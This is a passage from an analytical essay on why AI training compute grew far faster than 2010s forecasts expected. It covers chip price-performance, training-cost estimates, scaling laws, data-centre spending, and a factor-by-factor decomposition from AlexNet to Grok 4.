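The links between chips improved faster than the standard connection inside computers, whose bandwidth rose from 32 billion to 128 billion bytes a second between 2011 and 2023. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, gives each H100 chip 900 billion bytes a second. Two H100s in the same server can exchange a gigabyte of weights in a few milliseconds. The same exchange would have taken at least eight seconds over the ordinary Ethernet that Coates and colleagues avoided in 2013. Data still travels between distant servers over slower networks.

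This effort has kept utilisation from falling sharply but has not raised it much. Coates and colleagues had already reached between a fifth and a third of peak performance on gaming cards. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 20% to 70% for training runs, compared with 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work.

Peak speed can also understate improvements. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold.

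### From the Tesla K40 to Blackwell Ultra

Nvidia's Tesla K40, a data-centre chip that went on sale in November 2013, had a peak of 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra data-centre chip, from August 2025, at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which is 500 times as fast.

By Nvidia's specifications, the K40 has 7.1 billion transistors and the Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion, about 29 times as many. The newer chip is also physically larger. Manufacturing equipment can't print a single piece of silicon bigger than 858 square millimetres, so Nvidia joins two pieces that are each close to the limit. The total gain splits up roughly like this:

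| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger area of silicon | 3 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 10 |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | 2 |
| Matrix units, other design changes and a faster clock | 8 to 9 |
| **Total** | **about 500** |

The smaller transistors that Moore's law describes contributed only a factor of ten, while chip design and number format together contributed a factor of about 17. Forecasters in 2013 could not have foreseen either of these last two contributions from the general price series they used.

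Part of the gain also came from higher power use. The K40's power limit was 235 watts and the Blackwell Ultra's is up to 1,400, six times as much, so the gain per watt is around 80-fold.

The newer chip also costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that took the largest share of spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. If the K40 had cost about as much as the P100, the 500-fold gain in speed would be about a 90-fold gain in speed per dollar, or tenfold every six years.

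### Peak figures in different formats

The factor of 500 compares the K40's speed in 32-bit arithmetic with the Blackwell Ultra's in 16-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the Blackwell Ultra reaches 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is only 16 times the K40's speed and about three times its speed per dollar. Nvidia's L40, released in 2022, is faster than the Blackwell Ultra at 32-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia used most of the Blackwell Ultra's transistors for other things. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia rates the Blackwell Ultra at about 1.5 × 10^16 operations a second, 3,000 times the K40's 32-bit speed. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and developers can't use 4-bit numbers for every step of training.

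The same two chips differ by a factor of 16, 500 or 3,000, depending on the format, and comparisons can easily mix formats by accident. Epoch AI reports that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies about 100 times the speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the H100 is only about 50 times as fast, so it performs eight or nine times as much computation per dollar. The figure of 17 seems to assume a shorter format for the H100 than for the P100. That may be fair, since developers did move to shorter formats, but it doesn't measure the fall in the price of a given operation.

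One way to limit the problem is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long then gets the same score. By this measure, which Epoch AI uses for its newest price series, the GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance and 37 times its performance per dollar. However, the measure understates the developer's gain if a network trains just as well with 8 bits as with 16.

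### Fast and slow lanes

Specialised chips had been more efficient than CPUs for decades, yet few companies designed them. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) explains why by modelling a buyer's choice between a specialised chip and a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out faster, but its high design cost is spread over only as many chips as the buyer needs. When CPUs improve quickly, they soon make up much of the difference in speed, so the specialised chip pays off only if the buyer needs a large number.

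At the peak of Moore's law, the CPU performance a dollar bought rose by 48% a year. A specialised chip twice as fast as a CPU then needed sales of about a million to be worthwhile, and one 100 times as fast needed about 83,000. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that improvement slowed to 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, which cut the required sales to 81,000 and 15,000. The slowdown was therefore one reason AI accelerators became worth building. Neural networks also suited these chips unusually well, because the networks' calculations are parallel and regular and need little numerical precision.

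Thompson and Spanuth expect the shift to specialised chips to reinforce itself. As the best customers leave, CPU makers have fewer sales to pay for new factories, which cost about $7 billion each by 2017. CPUs then improve even more slowly, and more customers leave. They expect computing to divide into a fast lane, which includes deep learning, and a slow lane for programs that gain little from specialised chips or have too few users to pay for them.

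Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They treated CPUs, GPUs and cloud services as different ways of supplying a single product, computation, and found that its cost fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Thompson and Spanuth relied on a test of processor performance and an official US price index. Coyle and Hampton linked successive versions of a standard set of CPU tests and separated the time a computer takes for one task from its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Single tasks sped up more slowly after about 2005, but extra cores kept throughput improving at nearly its old rate until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton also cite researchers who doubt that many official indices capture improvements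 in quality.

A low average cost of computation doesn't help someone whose program needs one fast core, so the performance of such programs can improve slowly even while the average cost keeps falling. AI forecasts depend on how quickly specialised chips improve. These chips could have improved faster than CPUs did after 2005 but still more slowly than forecasters had assumed.

### How quickly prices fell

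Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years, which is equivalent to growing tenfold every 8.2 years. Among the 26 of these GPUs that machine learning researchers had used, it grew tenfold every 6.9 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better cards over time, rather than from the cards improving faster, and considered the slower rate more reliable.

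Their results help explain why AI Impacts had found such slow progress in 2017. AI Impacts had looked for the cheapest hardware, which improved more slowly than typical GPUs. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked only at the GPU with the best speed per dollar in each month, a tenfold gain took 9.8 years, close to the lower end of AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years.

Epoch AI has measured the performance buyers got per dollar from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, weighting each chip by how much they spent on it. Performance per dollar, in operations multiplied by bits, grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This is almost the same rate as Thompson and Spanuth give for CPUs at the peak of Moore's law. Growth was very uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Because the period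 is only three years long and includes one big change of chip generation, it is weak evidence for a long-run trend.

| Measurement | Period | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that Grace extrapolated in 2015 | | 4 |
| AI Impacts, cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | About 2007–2017 | 10 to 16 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 6.9 |
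| K40 to Blackwell Ultra, 32-bit to 16-bit | 2013–2025 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, average purchase, adjusted for format | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

Prices also depend on who is buying. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. These figures cover only the chips, and Epoch AI warns that servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost.

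### Testing the 2015 extrapolation

None of these measurements reaches the tenfold gain every four years that Grace assumed in 2015. Between the K40 and the Blackwell Ultra, that rate would have multiplied speed per dollar by nearly 900. The actual gain was about 90-fold, even with the shorter format. Counting the newer chip's 4-bit operations as equal to the K40's 32-bit ones would raise the gain to about 550-fold, still short of 900.

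Grace's extrapolation comes close to the actual price level, though not to the rate of decline. Grace started from about $3 for a billion FLOP/s in April 2015. If that price had fallen tenfold every four years, a dollar would have bought about 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average for the last quarter of 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second multiplied by bits, per dollar. That equals about 9 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers.

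The starting price was too high, which roughly cancelled the excessive rate of decline. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) acknowledged that later records put the price below $1 from 2008 onwards, and could not explain the discrepancy. Number format probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. The 2015 figure came from combinations of CPUs and GPUs running standard 64-bit tests, whereas the later records listed theoretical 32-bit peaks. A forecaster who had started from the GTX 780's price in 2013 and applied the four-year rate would have expected a dollar to buy about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s by the end of 2025, roughly 100 times what the average dollar bought in 16-bit arithmetic. That comparison is a little unfair, because gaming cards lack the memory and links that make data-centre chips expensive.

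Computation got cheaper more slowly than forecasters expected, and specialised chips made up only part of the difference. An AI project with a fixed budget would have gained less computing power between 2013 and 2025 than the four-year rate implied.

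## Why spending on training grew so much

Budgets for AI projects grew. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that cost about $1,000. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 a decade later would have cost about $800 million to buy, and that training GPT-4 cost $40 million. Both figures describe the same training run, so using one in place of the other can change a comparison with the older forecasts by a factor of 20.

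### Three ways to price the same run

The $800 million is the purchase price of all the chips, servers and networking equipment that the run used. The $40 million is an amortised cost, which covers only the value the hardware lost during the run and the electricity. A third method multiplies the number of chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average, partly because cloud providers add a profit margin and large developers rarely pay the public rate.

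The two GPT-4 figures are roughly consistent. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A total of $800 million works out to $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips reach the market. If the A100 had been on sale for two years when training began, the cluster was then worth about $420 million, and 95 days of use reduced its value by another $35 million. Electricity accounts for most of the remaining $5 million.

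Purchase cost is the right measure to compare with the older forecasts, because Sandberg and Grace asked how much computing speed a given sum would buy. It also shows how much money someone must raise before a training run can start, even when the developer rents its machines, as OpenAI mostly does. Amortised cost is closer to what a developer spends on a single model.

None of these figures includes experiments or salaries. When Cottier and colleagues counted the computation for GPT-4's whole development, the amortised hardware cost rose to $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. For the four models they examined this way, pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

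### From two graphics cards to a billion dollars

| Model | Year | Cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About $1,000 | Purchase of two graphics cards |
| AlexNet | 2012 | About $8 | The same cards, amortised over two years |
| Minerva | 2022 | $3.3 million | Amortised hardware, final run |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run |
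| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $800 million | Purchase of the cluster |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $600 million to $1.2 billion | Rental, final run |

The figure for Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller. The $8 figure for AlexNet is based on the same two-year lifetime and a training run of five or six days.

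The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rough estimate. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take about 400 million hours on a chip with a peak of just under 10^15 FLOP/s and 35% utilisation. Denain and Wu assume rental rates of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Larger runs have probably taken place since, as the leading companies now publish very little about how they train their models.

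Cottier and colleagues measured the trend with 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. From 2016 to the end of 2023, the amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The other two methods, based on rental and purchase costs, give different totals for a training run but a similar growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year. The rate was closer to 3 without the models that Google trained on its own chips, whose cost the researchers had to estimate.

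The estimated growth rate depends more on which models are included. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI found that spending grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, but only about 1.6 a year for the largest systems after 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs flattened the trend for the largest systems because they were extremely expensive for their time.

AlexNet is a slightly misleading starting point because it was cheap even for 2012, when Google was already using about $1 million of equipment for its experiment with YouTube images. The purchase cost of the hardware rose 800,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-4, or by a factor of 3.7 a year, but only 800-fold from Google's experiment to GPT-4, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The rest of the apparent growth since AlexNet came from money that a large company could have spent in 2012 but had not yet chosen to put into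 a network of that kind.

### When small improvements became valuable

Companies began to spend more because AI had reached a tipping point described by Stuart Russell, whom Muehlhauser cited in 2015. Past that point, the money from each improvement pays for research into the next, which Russell called a "virtuous cycle".

A company that sells $10 billion of advertising a year would take in an extra $100 million a year if a better network for choosing advertisements raised sales by 1%. The company pays to train the network once and can then use it for every customer. A university laboratory that trains an equally good network gets a published paper rather than revenue, so it could not justify the same budget.

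There is good evidence that such uses created demand for computing power. Google developed its first TPU because it feared that voice search would force it to double its data centres, and Meta runs large neural networks to choose what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports outside estimates that such systems used about half of Meta's AI computing power in mid-2025, and that its most advanced general models used the other half.

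The link to training budgets is less certain. The TPU only ran networks that Google had already trained, and companies rarely publish what they expect to earn from training a bigger network. Russell's explanation fits the timing well, but it is an informed observer's interpretation, and nobody has tested it against company accounts.

### Scaling laws

A company may want a better model for its commercial value without knowing whether ten times as much computation will produce one. In 2013 the evidence on this was mixed. For example, the 11-billion-weight network that Coates and colleagues trained was worse at detecting faces than their smaller one.

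Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found a surprisingly regular pattern in language models. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token of a text. When they divided the computation sensibly between the size of the model and the amount of text, the loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. Some such trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could train a series of small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it.

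Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and corrected the recipe. They fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of connections in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B and E are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Doubling the size of the model cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%, so increasing only one of them soon brings little improvement. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, and trained Chinchilla to show it. Chinchilla had 70 billion connections and outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, with about the same training compute.

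These laws encouraged spending, despite showing steeply diminishing returns, because they made the results of larger training runs more predictable. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a run could be fairly sure that the loss would fall, and by how much. Companies also had some reason to hope that a modest fall in loss would make a model noticeably more useful, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been much more capable than the last.

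At least one person in charge of a large budget took the scaling laws seriously. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper and went on to run Anthropic. Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

But scaling laws can't have started the growth in spending, because costs were already rising quickly in 2016, four years before Kaplan and colleagues published. The costs of individual models vary too much around the trend to show whether growth sped up afterwards. It seems more likely that the laws helped to keep the growth going when larger training runs had become too expensive to attempt on a hunch.

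Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its sales. The publication Transformer reports that many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, although it was the company's largest model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less computation for the initial training of GPT-5, because further training in step-by-step reasoning offered similar gains for much less money. The company was also short of chips. You estimated that it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have required a run of 10^27 FLOP, using at least 200,000 of them.

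### Revenue, investors and rivals

By then AI companies had begun to pay for larger clusters with revenue from sales. This is the best-documented part of the explanation, because much of it appears in company accounts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI.

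Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue also grew quickly, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

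Companies' revenue did not cover their spending, and investors made up the difference because they expected sales to keep growing. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, Epoch AI notes, citing The Information. Companies spend most of this money on things other than training the models they release. They use the same chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments, so Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter has to pay for everything else as well as training runs.

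Competition probably pushed spending up further, though its effect is hard to separate from that of rising demand, because a monopolist with the same customers might also have built enormous clusters. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another, roughly what OpenAI had spent on computing in 2025. Meta is spending heavily to catch up with the leaders.

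### Longer training runs

Developers also got more computation out of each cluster by training each model for longer. AlexNet trained for less than a week and GPT-4 for about three months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of that growth to longer runs.

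The share of the growth in training compute that came from longer runs is only approximate. Epoch AI finds that runs have become longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But it also estimates that the computing power used for each run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would mean that longer runs account for more than two-fifths. Developers often don't say how long they trained a model, and only 19 of the 42 models in the analysis had estimates of both length and compute.

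Training for longer increases the compute used in a run without requiring more chips, which was convenient when chips were scarce. But runs can't keep getting longer for many years. If their length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest would last a full year by around 2029, and a developer that spends a year on one run will finish with old hardware and old methods.

Epoch AI worked out how long a run is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date. An earlier start gives the chips more time to work, but a later start lets the developer use better chips and better algorithms. If the useful computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that ends on the fixed date achieves an amount proportional to

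L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. In a recent version, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027.

Rising budgets shorten the best length for a training run further, because a developer who waits to start will also have more money. In an earlier version of the calculation, Epoch AI found that the best length was about three and a half years when it counted only hardware progress, and nine months when it added the growth in budgets. The formula assumes that the developer chooses its chips and methods at the start and keeps them to the end, so a company that could add newer chips halfway through would have less reason to stop early. It would still have to release a model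 before its competitors did.

### Spending and data centres in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and that they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. In 2020, the largest cloud companies' capital spending was $97 billion, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

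Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon, for instance, spent $51 billion of the quarter's $79 billion on its cloud business. But at Google the "vast majority" went on technical infrastructure for AI, about two-thirds of it on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

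The companies' capital spending has started to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day after disappointing results, while Microsoft's shares rose. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand for its services still exceeded supply.

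Much of the money goes to chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 arrived along with the first rush of demand after ChatGPT.

In September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computing equipment could draw about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, ahead at about 1,037 megawatts. The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI expects one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

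Computing capacity has grown faster than power capacity because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centres had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in mid-2024. It expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.1 million by July 2026.

### Today's clusters and the old limits

The New Carlisle data centre had cost about $35 billion by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. That is 35,000 times Grace's limit of $1 million and 35 times the $1 billion that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a "Manhattan project". Inflation since 2008 makes the second ratio somewhat smaller, and a developer doesn't normally use an entire data centre for one training run. But companies were already close to the $1 billion limit when OpenAI trained GPT-4. In Sandberg's 2014 model, only about 3% of scenarios had a budget of $800 million or more, in any year.

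These differences greatly affect the dates. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every six years, as it roughly did between Nvidia's K40 and Blackwell Ultra, a project with $35 billion can afford a given machine about 27 years before a project with $1 million and about nine years before one with $1 billion.

The higher budget matters only from the year somebody is willing to spend it, and a forecaster would still have needed to know how much computation training requires. It therefore does not imply that human-level AI should have arrived 27 years early.

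### Whether forecasters could have foreseen the spending

People with much better information than the forecasters of 2013 also underestimated the growth in spending. In January 2023, with data on 124 systems, Epoch AI predicted that the cost of the largest training runs would grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year from 2025, partly because the earlier pace looked unsustainable. Financial analysts had the companies' accounts and public plans, but they raised their forecast of capital spending on AI in 2026 from about $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026, citing figures compiled by Reuters). It would be unreasonable to expect a researcher in 2013 to have predicted chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, or when their revenue would begin to pay for data centres.

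A forecaster could have seen that $1 billion was a low ceiling without predicting any of that. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $20 billion in 2008 money. Sandberg and Bostrom's "Manhattan project" thus had about a twentieth of the real one's budget, while New Carlisle cost roughly as much as the real one after adjusting for inflation. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion by the early 1970s, or around $100 billion in 2008 money. At its peak it took roughly 0.4% of US GDP, well below the share that computing infrastructure takes now. Private companies also made large, risky investments in technology, and chip makers were spending billions of dollars on each new factory.

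These precedents show that a rich country can pay for such a project, but not that anyone would pay for this one. The United States funded the Manhattan Project because of the Second World War and Apollo because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Most fields of research never receive money on that scale, however promising they seem to their researchers. In 2013 the best argument for a huge neural network was the results from a contest for labelling photographs, and a forecaster who gave a $35 billion cluster a high probability would have been guessing.

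The forecasts were about what would happen if human-level AI came within reach, and the forecasters thought it would be among the most important inventions in history. That belief is hard to reconcile with a training budget of $1 million, or even $1 billion. A government or company that thought it was a few years from such a machine would surely have paid more than the price of a chip factory.

Sandberg's model could have allowed for this fairly easily, since it already picked the budget at random. If the range had run from $1 million to $100 billion, the median budget would have risen from $32 million to about $316 million. That would have moved the hardware date earlier by as long as prices take to fall tenfold. Letting budgets respond to results would have been harder. In the model, a project close to success has no better chance of raising money than one that has just begun, whereas AI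 companies raised more each time their models improved.

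## How fast training compute grew and which factors account for it

Bigger budgets, faster chips and longer training runs increased the number of operations developers could use to train a model. Researchers have estimated that number for hundreds of models, so we can calculate how far its growth exceeded the forecasts and how much each factor contributed.

### The 2022 estimate

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI collected estimates of training compute for 123 milestone AI systems, the oldest from 1952. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these estimates against publication date, so the slope of each line gives a growth rate.

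| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |

The first doubling time is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, and the paper rounds it to 20 months in one place and 18 in another. Over roughly the same decades, the computing speed a dollar could buy grew tenfold about every five years, or doubled every 18 months. Training compute grew at nearly the same pace, so researchers had apparently not been spending much more on each new system than on the last. A forecaster who assumed a fixed budget in 2010 was therefore assuming that the field would continue as it had since the 1950s.

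The date when training compute began growing faster is uncertain, but the choice of date hardly affects the estimated doubling time. It is 5.6 months if the faster trend starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

The evidence for a separate group of very large models is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues started the group with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015 and suggested that big companies had broken away from the trend because they had more money. They picked its members by intuition, then found a statistical criterion that matched their choice, and said they were not confident in the distinction. Their paper gives the gap between the two groups as tenfold to a hundredfold in one passage and a hundredfold to a thousandfold in another. Newer data make the distinction look weaker still, because Epoch AI's current table includes a language model from December 2014 that used 3.0 × 10^20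 FLOP, almost as much as the first AlphaGo at 3.8 × 10^20.

### Updates to the trend

By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and had replaced the category of very large models with a simpler one, "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Training compute for all notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval: 3.7 to 4.6). The factor for frontier models was 5.3.

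However, growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. AlexNet's low cost fits this explanation.

The latest version of the table covers 428 notable models up to September 2025. The regression gives growth by a factor of 4.7 a year, although the figure in the headline above it is 4.4. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates annual growth by a factor of about 5, with an interval of 4 to 6. Most of these estimates correspond to a doubling every five to six months, close to the 2022 result.

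### The largest known runs

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Google's translation system GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Just under 10^27 |

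In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later.

The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly an octillion calculations, comes from The New York Times, as reported in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. It is plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, like Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, would need about four months to perform 9 × 10^26 operations.

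That would make GPT-6 Astra the largest run with a published estimate, but it would still be below the trend. Epoch AI's 2024 update tested the trend by starting from GPT-3 and assuming fourfold growth each year. This predicted 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date, half the actual figure. Extending the same line gives 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.7 × 10^26 for Grok 4, both a little too low. For autumn 2026, it gives about 2 × 10^27, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

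Either growth in the largest training runs has slowed, or someone has done a bigger run without publishing the details. At least some slowdown is plausible. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that companies are using a lot of their computing power on experiments to find better training methods, which doesn't count towards the final run.

### If training compute had kept its old pace

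Before 2010, training compute doubled every 20 months. If it had continued at that rate after AlexNet, it would have grown about 200-fold, to 10^20 FLOP, by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 used about five million times as much. The uncertainty in the earlier doubling time has little effect on this gap, since a doubling time of 17 months would give 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP and one of 29 months would give 2 × 10^19.

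Training compute doubled 30 times from AlexNet to Grok 4. If each doubling had taken 20 months, the increase would have taken 50 years, and a training run of Grok 4's size would have arrived in about 2062.

The hardware forecasts of the time were slightly more optimistic than that, because they expected prices to fall faster. In 2015, Grace extrapolated a tenfold gain in compute per dollar every four years. At that rate, a project with a fixed budget would gain a factor of about 1,600 between September 2012 and July 2025. With AlexNet's $1,000 budget and training time, it would have reached 7 × 10^20 FLOP, an increase of 3.2 orders of magnitude. The actual increase was 9.0 orders of magnitude. Something other than the expected fall in prices must account for the remaining 5.8, a factor of nearly 700,000.

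### Dividing the growth from AlexNet to Grok 4

Training compute is the product of spending, FLOP/s per dollar, utilisation and training time, so its growth is the product of the growth in each. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributed. For example, if spending rises tenfold and the other factors together rise a hundredfold, compute rises a thousandfold, and spending accounts for one of the three orders of magnitude.

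The inputs to the compute estimate for AlexNet are fairly reliable. Its two graphics cards had a combined peak of 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so they could have performed 1.5 × 10^18 operations in five and a half days at full speed. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.7 × 10^17 operations therefore implies a utilisation of 31%.

Some of the inputs for Grok 4 are guesses. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 data centre as having the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips from February 2025. The calculation below assumes that the training run used all of them, with 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, which implies that it lasted 84 days. It also assumes a price of $35,000 per chip, including a share of the servers and network, slightly more than the per-chip cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 cluster.

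| Factor | AlexNet | Grok 4 | Growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | $1,000 | $7 billion | 7 million | 6.85 |
| Price-performance, apart from number format | | | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit | 2 | 0.30 |
| Utilisation | 31% | 35% | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 84 days | 15 | 1.18 |
| **Training compute** | **4.7 × 10^17** | **5.0 × 10^26** | **1.1 billion** | **9.03** |

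Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. Longer training accounts for 13%, and cheaper computation, including the shorter numbers, for only 11%.

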